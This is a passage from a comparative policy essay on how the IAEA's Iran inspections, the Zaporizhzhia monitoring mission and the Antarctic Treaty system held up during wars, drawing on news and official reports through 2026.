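The IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz and to a heavy water plant at Khondab. Iran reported four attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April, and the IAEA saw damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Inspectors nevertheless returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

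On 10 June the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions (Reuters, 2026). About a week later the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But fighting broke out again, and the bombed sites stayed closed.

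On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Murphy (2026) noted in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that Iran had threatened to retaliate and that its allies Russia and China could veto any action by the Council. Russia, China and Niger had voted against all three resolutions. Three days after the vote, inspectors began another visit to Bushehr.

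The table sets out where inspectors were able to work.

| Period | Sites inspectors entered | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 June 2025 | Declared sites, including Fordow, but no centrifuge workshops since 2021 | Finding of non-compliance |
| 13 June to 26 August 2025 | None | Strikes and Iran's law suspending cooperation |
| 27 August to mid-November 2025 | Bushehr and four undamaged facilities in Tehran | Cairo agreement |
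| Mid-November 2025 to 27 February 2026 | The other undamaged sites, except a power plant in the early stages of construction | Board resolution and the end of the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February to November 2026 | Bushehr only | War, a second resolution and the report to the Security Council |

Nobody from the IAEA has entered a bombed site since the strikes of June 2025.

Both sides have simplified this record. The Jerusalem Post (2026) wrote that Iran had refused access to all its facilities since June 2025, apart from a visit to Bushehr. This leaves out the inspections in Tehran, Isfahan and Karaj. In June 2026 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that Iran had granted access to "all unaffected facilities", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities*. That was nearly true before the second war, but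 since 28 February 2026 Iran has kept inspectors out of every undamaged site except Bushehr.

### Why Bushehr stayed open

Iran probably lets inspectors into Bushehr because doing so carries little risk, while it would lose something by keeping them out. Damage alone cannot explain the difference in access, because the attackers also struck the Bushehr site, though not the reactor.

The Bushehr reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, far below weapons grade. The NPT forbids its members to supply such fuel to a state without nuclear weapons unless the fuel is under safeguards. If Iran shut the inspectors out, Russia could hardly keep delivering fuel without breaking the treaty, and Iran would lose the supply for a power station it needs. The bombed enrichment plants lack this mutual dependence because Iran built them to avoid relying on foreign suppliers.

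Inspectors' visits to Bushehr give the IAEA some assurance about the reactor, but the inspectors learn nothing there about the missing uranium, which is the agency's main concern. Iran can point to the visits as evidence that it has not abandoned its obligations. An attacker would learn little from them, because Bushehr is a large power station whose location is well known.

### Could inspections guide an attack?

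Iran's most serious objection is that inspectors' findings could be used in another bombing. In a statement to member states on 18 November 2026, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran said that the United States, as a member of the Board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that there was no solid guarantee against the use of that information in further attacks. Iran also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

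One incident gives the objection some support. After the Fordow inspection of May 2025, two inspectors took pages of the plant's design information to Vienna instead of leaving them in the IAEA's office at the site. The IAEA admitted the mistake and returned the pages on 26 May. Less than four weeks later, American aircraft bombed Fordow. Iran then withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors. The IAEA called this unjustified because the pages, though they partly described the plant's interior, contained nothing that compromised its security, and there had been no breach of confidentiality.

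There is no public evidence that the pages reached either attacker, and both had other sources. The American, British and French governments had revealed Fordow's existence in 2009, and Israeli agents seized a large part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Plans of buildings that inspectors had visited for years were probably among the less valuable information an inspection could reveal.

Knowing where the enriched uranium is now would be far more valuable. On the day of the first strikes, Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The IAEA has since been unable to say where the stock is or how much survived, although it believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site. A full declaration followed by inspections would give the IAEA this information, but the US air force might get it too.

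The Board made this worry harder to dismiss in November 2025, when it passed a resolution asking Grossi to report the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of the stockpile. The United States sponsored that resolution, sits on the Board that receives the reports, and had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites five months earlier. The Board also makes many of these reports public within days. The report of 27 February 2026 described regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA had seen the traffic on commercial satellite images, so the US government could have seen it too, and the strikes that the IAEA listed over the next three months did not include the tunnels. But readers of a report based on a new inspection would learn whether the uranium was still inside.

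Iran's fear is therefore reasonable when it comes to the surviving uranium. It is a much weaker reason to keep inspectors out of the Tehran Research Reactor and other undamaged sites, which they had visited repeatedly and whose locations were already known. If Iran wants inspections to resume, the fear also doesn't explain why it has not proposed a way to keep the locations confidential. The IAEA had even offered to examine the design of the undiscovered Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran.

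The Western governments have mostly replied with legal arguments. In a joint statement of September 2026, published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States said that safeguards obligations "are not negotiable" and that no circumstances allowed Iran to suspend them. They acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections, but did not respond to the point about targeting. Their reading of the agreement is sound, but the United States was asking Iran to disclose where its uranium was while the US president threatened to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities again.

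### Are inspections impossible under threat?

Iran also made a practical argument when the Board voted in September 2026. Najafi said that airstrikes had made safe access "materially impossible", and that Iran had not stopped or suspended its obligations but could not carry them out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The four governments replied that there was no current technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out, citing the IAEA, which said it could return at short notice.

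Najafi's claim is true of some weeks, since the IAEA itself stopped work when the bombing began in June 2025 and again in February 2026. But the rest of the record is evidence against it. Twelve days after Iran called normal safeguards impracticable, its officials took inspectors to two sites. Inspectors also worked at Bushehr in June and September 2026, during a war and at a site the attackers had already hit. Grossi pointed out that his inspectors had kept working in Ukraine, which he considered a worse war zone.

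The bombed sites are more dangerous than a working power station because of collapsed tunnels and possible contamination. Nobody from the IAEA has been inside to assess the danger, so the Western claim that no technical obstacle prevents inspections rests partly on the IAEA's willingness to take the risk. Iran could still have sent the report it owes on the state of the sites and the uranium, which requires no foreign visit. It has not, which suggests that its main reasons for refusing inspections are secrecy and leverage.

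Iran has also changed its conditions. In February 2026 it wanted an end to the threats. In August Mohammad Eslami, head of its atomic energy organisation, demanded an agreed protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that even talks about monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Later that month Eslami ruled out inspections of attacked or threatened sites until the IAEA condemned the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026).

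A wartime protocol is a practical request that the IAEA could negotiate, while condemning the attacks would not protect inspectors or confidential information. On the first day of the strikes, Grossi had told the Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and recalled resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of international law. Iran wanted him to condemn the attackers more forcefully. He depends on the cooperation of both Iran and the United States, so he would have risked his relationship with the United States to repair the one with Iran.

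Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused the Western states of attacking the sites, disrupting verification and then using the disruption as a pretext for a resolution. His accusation is only partly right, because the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the uranium traces, a breach it had established the day before the first strikes. The strikes did start the separate dispute over access to the bombed sites.

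### What survives, and what the IAEA no longer knows

Iran's safeguards arrangement has legally survived two rounds of attacks. Iran is still a party to the NPT, its safeguards agreement is still in force, and its officials say they intend to resume full implementation when conditions allow. But routine safeguards work has shrunk to one power station, and the arrangement has failed at its main task during the crisis, because the IAEA cannot say whether Iran has diverted any of its enriched uranium.

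The loss also grows with time. If inspectors had returned in July 2025, they could have compared the uranium with measurements a few weeks old. Now they would have to account for about 18 months of possible movements, using records that Iran wrote while nobody was checking. Better legal terms would not fill that gap in the inspectors' knowledge. The four governments raised the problem again at the Board's November 2026 meeting and accused Iran of stonewalling, but neither side changed its position.

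North Korea broke with the IAEA more openly. In 1994, during a dispute over how much plutonium it had made, it unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to work out the reactor's history. It then accepted a freeze on the site, which inspectors monitored with seals and cameras. In December 2002 it removed the equipment and expelled the inspectors, and the following month it announced it was leaving the NPT. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors went back to Yongbyon in 2007 to monitor a shutdown, until North Korea expelled them again in 2009.

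Iran has not gone that far, and the visits to Bushehr keep IAEA staff in contact with its officials. But Iran International reported that Iranian lawmakers considered leaving the NPT after the Board's vote of November 2025. A member can leave with three months' notice, and Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only while Iran is a party to the treaty.

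## International monitors at the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

The IAEA has done better on the front line in Ukraine than in Iran. Its staff have worked continuously at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022, although Russian forces hold the plant and fighting has stayed close to it.

Zaporizhzhia is Europe's largest nuclear plant, with six reactors that could together supply 5.7 gigawatts of electricity. Russian troops seized it in early March 2022. The plant stands beside the Dnipro River, the front line in this area, and Ukrainian forces hold the opposite bank.

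The reactors have produced no power since 2022. Their fuel and the spent fuel in the storage pools still give off heat, so electric pumps have to keep cooling water moving. Before the war, the plant could draw on ten outside power lines. When none of them works, it relies on diesel generators, and if the diesel ran out, the nuclear fuel could eventually melt.

### What the monitors may see

In summer 2025 the IAEA had no more than 14 people at a time across five Ukrainian nuclear sites. Those at Zaporizhzhia inspect the plant, apply safeguards and report to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, but they cannot give orders to the operators or the soldiers.

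The IAEA's monitors regularly visited the reactor halls, control rooms, fuel stores and emergency generators in the summer of 2025, according to the agency's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025). They watched tests of the generators and took their own radiation readings. They could often talk to staff, though security personnel sometimes prevented open conversation. Armed troops kept them out of the western part of the turbine halls, where they had reported a military presence. The plant's managers had barred them from the central warehouse since July 2024, so they could not fully check the supply of spare parts. After a reported drone attack on the training centre in July 2025, they asked to see the damage but did not get permission.

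The monitors could therefore check most of what matters for cooling the reactors, but could not confirm that Russia was keeping heavy weapons out of the plant. Iran similarly opened Bushehr to inspectors but kept its enrichment plants closed to them.

The plant's managers let the monitors into one area that had been closed to them when it needed repairs. In summer 2025 the monitors could not enter the switchyard of the neighbouring thermal power station, which connects the nuclear plant to its backup line. After military activity damaged the switchyard in February 2026, the monitors went in and watched the repairs every day until the line was restored on 5 March, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*.

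The mission depends on the consent of both governments. Ukraine owns the plant and asked the IAEA for help, while Russia controls access to the site. Grossi met President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in Kyiv on 3 June 2025. Three days later, in the Russian city of Kaliningrad, he discussed safe passage for his teams with Alexey Likhachev, the head of Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom.

New teams have to cross the front line to relieve their colleagues. The IAEA had completed 20 of these rotations at Zaporizhzhia by June 2024, about one a month. By the end of August 2025 it had sent 217 missions to the five Ukrainian sites, and half of the 176 people involved had gone more than once. The crossings are dangerous. A drone badly damaged an IAEA vehicle during a rotation in December 2024, and in February 2025 the IAEA cancelled a handover on the day it was due because of heavy fighting. It completed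 the rotation about two weeks later, when a team arrived through Russian-held territory for the first time. Ukraine's foreign ministry protested, since the choice of route could be taken as a position on who governs the area.

### The five principles

On 30 May 2023, Grossi presented five principles for protecting the plant to the UN Security Council:

1. Nobody should attack the plant or launch attacks from it.
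2. Nobody should use it to store heavy weapons, or as a base for troops who could attack from it.
3. Nobody should put its outside power supply at risk.
4. All the equipment essential to its safe operation should have protection from attack and sabotage.
5. Nobody should do anything that undermines these principles.

These rules do not cover who owns the plant, which country's regulator may license it or when the Russian forces must leave. The second principle does not clearly rule out armed guards, so Russia can claim to respect it while keeping National Guard soldiers and armoured vehicles on the site. The rules also include no procedure for deciding who has broken them and no penalty for doing so.

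The IAEA has taken a position on the plant's ownership separately from its safety rules. In November 2022 its Board refused to recognise Russia's attempt to take over the plant, and in 2023 its General Conference of all member states called for the plant's immediate return to Ukrainian control. IAEA reports that mention the Russian regulator or Russian supplies at the plant carry a footnote citing the UN resolution that declared Russia's annexation of the area invalid. Governments can thus argue over sovereignty in Vienna, while the two armies can follow a short list of safety rules without giving up their claims to the plant.

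### How one repair worked

On 23 September 2025 the plant lost its last working power line, the 750-kilovolt Dniprovska line. Its backup, the 330-kilovolt Ferosplavna-1 line, had been down since May. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the damage. According to Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that ran the plant before the occupation, Ukraine offered to repair the backup line if the Russian military guaranteed the repair workers' safety.

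The IAEA proposed temporary ceasefires around two sites, one on each side of the front, so that each country's technicians could repair the damage there. Both governments accepted after what Grossi called "weeks of complex negotiations", according to World Nuclear News' *External power restored to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant after 30 days*. Work began on 18 October. The plant's Russian-appointed managers said the Russian Defence Ministry would play a key role in keeping the work safe, according to Reuters' *Repairs begin on Zaporizhzhia power plant lines after ceasefire zones established* (2025). Russia's foreign ministry said Ukraine had also given security guarantees.

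Specialists had to clear mines from both zones before technicians could replace broken cables on the Dniprovska line, repair an arm of one pylon and fit new insulators. Monitors based at the plant watched the repairs. On 23 October the Ukrainian grid operator switched the line on, and two minutes later the plant's switchyard had full power. Monitors followed this from the plant's electrical control room, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine. The negotiations had taken more than three weeks, and the repair took five days.

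The backup line took longer to repair. Technicians found two more broken cables outside the ceasefire zone, and another truce for that line began on 7 November.

The monitors let each army check whether the other was keeping to the terms. Without them, each side would have had to rely on the other's account of what was happening on the opposite bank.

### Nine ceasefires and 28 power losses

By 5 December 2026, the IAEA had arranged nine local ceasefires for repairs. The table covers five of them.

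| Ceasefire | Line | Wait since the line failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 18 October 2025 | Main | 25 days | Power back on 23 October |
| Fifth, 27 February 2026 | Backup | 17 days | Line back on 5 March |
| Sixth, 5 June 2026 | Main | 73 days | Technicians finished in June, but the line was still out of service in December |
| Seventh, early September 2026 | Backup | About 16 days | Power back on 7 September |
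| Ninth, 5 December 2026 | Backup | 10 days | Power back the same day |

The sixth ceasefire was the hardest, because the damaged section hung over the river. The plant's managers said that within hours of the truce starting, a drone dropped a munition on Russian soldiers clearing mines and injured five. Ukraine said it remained committed to the truce, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief calls for restraint, adherence to ceasefire near Zaporizhzhia* (2026). NEI Magazine reported that Grossi spent the weekend talking to both sides and that IAEA staff began to monitor the mine clearance, which they had not done in the five earlier truces.

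The repairs went ahead with monitors on both banks, but the line still could not carry power. A substation 100 kilometres away had been damaged in May, before the truce began, according to World Nuclear News' *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA* (2026). The truce applied only around the broken cables, so it could not protect the rest of the grid.

From then on the plant depended on the backup line, which failed again on 25 November 2026, causing the plant's 28th total loss of outside power. To save diesel, the operators turned off the heating and two of the four generators that had started, and ran the cooling pumps only part of the time, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). On 1 December the plant reported its first delivery of diesel since March. The ninth ceasefire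 began four days later, and technicians restored power by the evening while an IAEA team observed the work on the Ukrainian side, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) and AFP's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026).

### Can the mission do more harm than good?

The monitors have not stopped the attacks. The plant lost all outside power ten times between the invasion and October 2025, and 18 more times in the following 13 months, when the IAEA arranged all nine ceasefires. One of these losses came in June 2026, during a ceasefire, after an attack on a substation across the river.

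The monitors also do little to hold attackers accountable. In June 2025, after a reported drone attack about 600 metres from a reactor, they saw a truck and burnt vegetation from a distance but could not get close enough to examine any debris. They can usually confirm explosions or damage but not who was responsible, so an army can attack the grid and deny it.

Another objection is that a UN agency's presence makes the occupation look normal. In June 2025, Russia's nuclear regulator told the monitors that it was inspecting two of the reactors to license them under Russian rules, and the monitors could only promise to follow developments. The plant's managers credited the October 2025 repair to "close cooperation" between the IAEA and Rosatom, which sounds like ordinary business between an agency and an operator. Russia was still detaining Ukrainian employees of the plant in September 2026,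 according to an EU (2026) statement to the IAEA's Board.

Ukraine, which has the most to lose from such an impression, wants the monitors to stay. Zelenskyy told Grossi in June 2025 that their permanent presence was important. Ukraine also aligned itself with the EU statement praising the IAEA for remaining at the plant and demanding that Russia hand the plant back. If the monitors left, Russia would be the only source of information from inside the plant. The worry about appearances would grow if Russia restarted a reactor under its own licence with the monitors still there, but the IAEA's understanding is that no reactor will restart while the conflict endangers the plant.

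Defenders of the mission usually argue that both armies fear the same accident. Grossi says that "no one benefits from a nuclear disaster". The behaviour of both sides partly supports this view. Ukraine supplies electricity to the occupied plant, and Ukraine's grid operator still communicates with the plant about power, although the plant has no official contact with the country's nuclear regulator. Likhachev has acknowledged that the plant cannot run on diesel indefinitely.

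But this fear has not kept the fighting away from the power lines. Losing outside power does not cause an accident by itself, and the generators have carried the plant through outages of up to 30 days, so an army can damage the grid and still expect time for a repair. The two sides seem to cooperate more readily as that time runs out. In early September 2026, Grossi warned that the generators could run out of fuel within about ten days, and the seventh ceasefire followed within days. The sixth took two months to negotiate. The backup line was still supplying the plant during that time, but the broken cables over the river also made the repair harder.

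### Why it works between states at war

A release of radiation from the plant would threaten both the Russian soldiers there and the Ukrainian towns across the river, and nobody can be sure in advance which way the wind would carry it. In Iran, by contrast, the attackers were far away, and the government worried more about what inspectors would reveal than about an accident.

The monitors' task is also narrow. A ceasefire covers a stretch of power line for a few days, so neither army gives up ground or stops fighting elsewhere. The monitors' observations of cables and pumps have little military value, and Russia keeps them out of places where they might learn something more useful to Ukraine. These limits weaken their checks on the five principles, but accepting them under protest has probably helped the monitors stay at the plant.

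Each agreement is easier to defend at home because it doesn't mention sovereignty. After the repair of September 2026, Energoatom credited "the professional work of Ukrainian power engineers", while the plant's Russian-appointed managers reported that their systems had returned to normal (World Nuclear News, *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days*, 2026). Neither had to mention the other's claim to the plant.

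These conditions would be weaker without mutual dependence. Russia needs Ukraine's grid to keep the reactors cool, and Ukraine needs the Russian-appointed operators to prevent an accident on its territory. The plant's managers told the monitors in 2025 that one of its switchyards could already take power from lines connected to the Russian grid. That connection is evidently not a substitute yet, since the plant has kept falling back on diesel generators whenever the Ukrainian lines fail. When the monitors asked about plans for a Russian supply, the managers said that the matter was confidential or that they had no information. If Russia built a reliable connection, it would no longer need a truce with Ukraine to keep the plant cool, while Ukraine would depend on Russia as much as before.

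## The Antarctic Treaty during the Falklands War and since

Unlike Russia and Ukraine at Zaporizhzhia, Britain and Argentina could each run their Antarctic research stations without the other. Each also claimed the land where the other's stations stood. In April 1982 they went to war over the Falkland Islands, roughly 1,000 kilometres to the north. The Antarctic Treaty, which both had signed in 1959, remained in force throughout the war, and their delegates attended the same meeting for two and a half weeks during the fighting.

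### How the treaty sets a dispute aside

Seven states claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap on and around the Antarctic Peninsula, the part closest to South America. Howkins (2008), in *Frozen Empires*, traces the dispute to a clash between British imperialism and South American nationalism. In 1952 Argentine sailors at Hope Bay, on the peninsula, fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing supplies.

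Scientists began cooperating in Antarctica before their governments agreed on a treaty. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, twelve countries ran stations there on the informal understanding that this would not affect anyone's territorial claims. In 1958 the international scientific unions set up what is now the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR) to continue the work, and the twelve governments signed the treaty the following year. William Budd, an Australian glaciologist, later said that the treaty came only "after SCAR provided an international political framework", according to SpaceRef.

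Article IV of the treaty keeps territorial claims as they were in 1959. A state that joins does not give up its own claim or recognise anyone else's. Its later actions cannot improve its legal position, because acts that take place while the treaty is in force cannot "constitute a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim", according to the text reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Antarctic Treaty*. No state can make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

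Without Article IV, a government might feel obliged to protest or send troops when a rival builds a station on land it claims, because silence could later count as consent. Under Article IV, it can ignore the station without weakening its legal claim. The IAEA's five principles for Zaporizhzhia avoid the subject of ownership. Article IV goes further by preventing cooperation from counting as evidence of ownership.

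The treaty also bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests south of 60 degrees south, although states may use soldiers and military equipment for research or other peaceful purposes. To check compliance, Article VII gives every member with a say in decisions the right to appoint observers to carry out inspections (FCO, 1961). These observers may enter any station at any time, and the state that runs it cannot refuse. The IAEA has never had such freedom in Iran. Antarctica has no government that everyone recognises, and inspectors don't need a visa to go there.

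Antarctic inspections are fairly weak in other ways. They are usually short summer visits, and inspectors cannot punish violations. Inspectors may see a satellite dish without learning how a government uses the data.

According to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*, only 29 of the treaty's members, the "consultative parties", make decisions, and they do so by consensus. They are the twelve original signatories and later members that have shown serious interest in Antarctica by doing substantial research there. Existing consultative parties must agree by consensus to admit another.

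### The meetings of 1982

On 8 April 1982, six days after Argentina invaded the Falklands, the British embassy in Washington asked the American government to get an assurance from Argentina that it would leave Britain's Antarctic stations alone. A State Department memorandum of 14 April assessing the danger cited a CIA study, according to which Argentina was perhaps the country most likely to abandon the treaty if another state threatened its position in Antarctica. The Argentine military ran seven of the country's eight permanent stations there. Even so, officials put the chance of an Argentine attack in Antarctica at no more than one in ten if naval fighting broke out, unless Argentina suffered heavy losses at sea and looked for any way to retaliate.

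Argentina suffered heavy losses, including 323 people killed when a British submarine sank the cruiser General Belgrano on 2 May. Argentine forces still left the British stations in Antarctica alone.

Francis Pym, the foreign secretary, told Parliament on 8 April that inspections supported the view that Argentina was observing the Antarctic Treaty (Hansard, 1982). On 30 April, the prime minister's office received the FCO's *Antarctic Treaty*, a minute by a Foreign Office lawyer on how a state of war with Argentina would affect the treaty.

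The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) opened its first meeting in Hobart, Australia, on 25 May. The commission regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean under a convention that the treaty's members had negotiated. The table shows what was happening in the war at the same time.

| Date in 1982 | The war | Antarctic business |
|---|---|---|
| 2–7 April | Argentina seizes the Falklands and South Georgia | CCAMLR's convention comes into force on 7 April |
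| 25 May | Argentine aircraft sink the destroyer HMS Coventry | CCAMLR's first meeting opens |
| 28 May | The two armies fight at Goose Green | Argentina deposits its ratification of the convention |
| 8 June | Argentine aircraft bomb British landing ships | CCAMLR's scientific committee is in its second day |
| 11 June | British troops begin their assault on the hills around Stanley | CCAMLR adopts its first budgets by consensus |
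| 14 June | Argentine forces surrender | Talks on Antarctic mining open in Wellington |

CCAMLR's *Rapport de la premiere reunion de la Commission* (1982) lists six Argentine delegates and four British ones. Three of the Argentines worked in their foreign ministry's "Antarctic and Malvinas Directorate" (Malvinas is the Argentine name for the Falklands). John Heap, the head of the Foreign Office's polar section, led the British team.

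The report does not mention the war. The delegates argued about whether the European Economic Community could be a member, who could observe meetings, and whether to require a quorum. The Community had banned Argentine imports in April because of the invasion, so the question of its membership might easily have led to a quarrel about the war. Some unnamed delegations objected to its membership, but after consultations everyone agreed that the Community qualified. When the delegates could not agree on a quorum, they left it out, noting that all members would probably attend every meeting anyway. They also decided that after Australia's term the chair would rotate among members in alphabetical order.

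Delegations approve such reports line by line, so the absence of the war shows that both sides were willing to leave it out, but not what the mood was outside the formal sessions.

Argentine and British participants were among those who described their countries' research on Antarctic marine life, and all said their countries were willing to share data, according to CCAMLR's *Report of the First Meeting of the Scientific Committee* (1982). They asked the new secretariat to write directly to scientists and institutes in member countries. They also relied on SCAR, whose specialists already had a large Southern Ocean research programme, to review the state of the ecosystem.

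The mining talks in Wellington were more awkward to host. New Zealand had ordered Argentina's diplomats out soon after the invasion, according to The Press' *Argentina ignoring N.Z. overtures* (1982), and offered to resume relations only after the war, according to *N.Z. restores links with Argentina*. Argentina still took part in the talks and submitted a paper on the legal nature of Antarctic ice. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that the parties had reached no agreement on minerals but had drawn up a framework for further discussion and arranged to meet again in January 1983.

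That December, an MP asked why the government was letting 132 Argentine military personnel stay in the territory Britain claimed. Cranley Onslow, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the treaty allowed military staff for peaceful purposes and that he had no evidence of any other purpose, so it would be "contrary to the Antarctic treaty for us to remove them" (Hansard). Both countries were back at CCAMLR's second meeting in 1983 (CCAMLR 1983).

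### Was Antarctica simply too remote to fight over?

Some of this restraint probably had little to do with the treaty. State Department officials pointed out that capturing British stations would give Argentina no military advantage and that attacking unarmed scientists would bring wide condemnation. The war also took place during the southern autumn and winter, when darkness and sea ice make Antarctic operations very difficult.

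But the officials also gave reasons that depended on the treaty. Under Article IV, seizing the stations would not have strengthened Argentina's claim. Twenty-four other parties, including the Soviet Union, would have opposed the seizure. It would also have damaged a system that was writing rules on fish and minerals and that gave Argentina more influence than it could expect under any likely replacement.

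South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands help separate the two explanations. Like Antarctica, they are cold, remote and almost empty, and until 1962 Britain governed them together with its Antarctic claim as dependencies of the Falklands. But they lie north of 60 degrees south, so the treaty does not cover them. Argentina seized South Georgia on 3 April 1982, and British forces retook it three weeks later. On 20 June British forces captured an Argentine station on Southern Thule, in the South Sandwich Islands, about 60 kilometres north of the treaty boundary. Within six months, Onslow explained why Britain could not remove Argentine personnel from the area south of that boundary.

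The comparison is imperfect because Argentina already had stations on the Antarctic Peninsula and had less to gain by seizing land there. Still, remoteness alone did not keep Argentina and Britain from fighting over empty islands.

The treaty's members were also partly responsible for the low stakes. Keating (1982) warned in *Antarctic Minerals Regime*, a White House staff note dated 8 June, that the claims would become more than a legal matter once mining was close. Keating cited the Falklands as evidence that pride and money prevent governments from accepting rival claims. The members spent six years negotiating a mining convention and completed it in 1988, but then dropped it. In 1991 they agreed to ban mining instead, so Article IV has never been tested by an oil rush.

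### Walkouts over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two consultative parties were at war again, and this time the war came up at the meetings. At the treaty meeting in Berlin that May, delegates from about two dozen countries walked out while a Russian delegate spoke. CCAMLR met in Hobart in October, the same month Russian bombing damaged Ukraine's Antarctic research centre in Kyiv. Almost 20 delegations left during a Russian address on the first day, according to Crikey, an Australian news site. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, reported that members spent considerable time on statements about Ukraine and whether to include them in the meeting report, but did most of their business as usual.

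A government can walk out of a speech in protest and still vote on fishing limits an hour later. In the Arctic Council, by contrast, seven of the eight members stopped attending. CCAMLR's alphabetical rota, which dates from 1982, then gave Ukraine the chair for 2023 and 2024, and Russia kept attending.

The war in Ukraine may have done more harm to decisions on membership. Canada, which supports Ukraine, and Belarus, which supports Russia, have both applied to become consultative parties. Neither had won consensus by the end of the 2025 treaty meeting in Milan. The formal test is research in Antarctica, so the stalemate seems to come from countries tying membership to the war.

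### Does consensus keep the system whole or idle?

CCAMLR's worst deadlock began before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Australian Antarctic Division's *CCAMLR meeting* reports that members failed to agree in 2015 on a marine protected area off East Antarctica, which would have restricted fishing there. In 2016 they created a very large one in the Ross Sea. Since then Russia and China have blocked proposals for East Antarctica, the Weddell Sea and the Antarctic Peninsula, and the October 2025 meeting ended without progress. Argentina and Chile drew up the peninsula proposal, and Britain supported it despite claiming the same coast, so the three countries' territorial dispute is evidently not the obstacle.

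Russia and China argue that the scientific case for closing these waters is weak and that the convention permits fishing. The convention does count "rational use" as part of conservation. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Introducing the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR)*, members may fish so long as stocks can renew themselves and the species that feed on them do not suffer. Russia has also suspected claimant states of using protected areas to strengthen their territorial claims, and Australia and France first proposed the East Antarctic area, which lies off coasts they claim. But years of further research have not ended the objections. In 2022 Joji Morishita, a Japanese delegate, told Crikey that members were struggling to break the deadlock because science could no longer settle it.

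Defenders of consensus can point out that no state has ever left the Antarctic Treaty. In 2022, Russia's opponents voted against it in other bodies. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March, and the UN General Assembly suspended it from the Human Rights Council in April. Russia's opponents could not outvote it in the Antarctic bodies, which decide by consensus, so it had little reason to leave. Similarly, in 1982 Britain could not have pushed through a decision against Argentina, and Argentina could ratify a convention during the war without fearing that Britain and its allies would use it against Argentine interests.

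The effect of a veto depends largely on whether a rule has an end date. The bans on military activity and mining and the right of inspection continue without renewal, so a veto protects them. Many of CCAMLR's fishing rules expire after a season or a few years, so a single member can end them by blocking renewal.

This happened at South Georgia, whose waters CCAMLR's convention covers. The British government had assured Parliament that the convention would not affect British sovereignty there (Hansard, 1980). In 2021 Russia blocked the catch limit for toothfish, a valuable deep-water species, around the island. Britain licensed boats to fish there anyway. Argentina, which also claims the island, protested, and the United States refused to accept the fish. The deadlock stirred up a sovereignty dispute that the shared catch limit had helped to keep quiet.

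Krill, the small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat, are a larger problem. For years a CCAMLR rule spread the krill catch over several areas, so that boats would not take too much from the places where these animals feed. Members failed to renew it in 2024. The next season the fleet reached the overall limit of 620,000 tonnes for the first time, and the fishery closed early, in August 2025.

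The critics are therefore right about new conservation measures, and the deadlock over krill made things worse. Elsewhere the system still works. CCAMLR sets catch limits for other toothfish fisheries, and the treaty meetings approve management plans for protected sites on land. The problems are mostly in fishing, where members can make money now and must reach a new agreement every few years. Britain and Argentina had an easier task in 1982, because the rules that kept their war out of Antarctica would stay in force even without a new agreement.

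## The Arctic Council after 2022

The seven Arctic Council members other than Russia stopped attending its meetings a week after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and their ministers have not met a Russian counterpart there since. One of the seven, Norway, has still agreed fishing quotas with Russia every autumn or winter. Antarctic delegates walked out on Russian speakers in 2022 but came back to vote.

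### A forum without a treaty

Canada, Denmark (which includes Greenland), Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States founded the council in Ottawa in 1996. They used a political declaration rather than a treaty, so members have no legal duty to take part. The eight states decide by consensus and take turns chairing the council for two years. Their ministers normally meet once per term, and diplomats called Senior Arctic Officials run the council in between.

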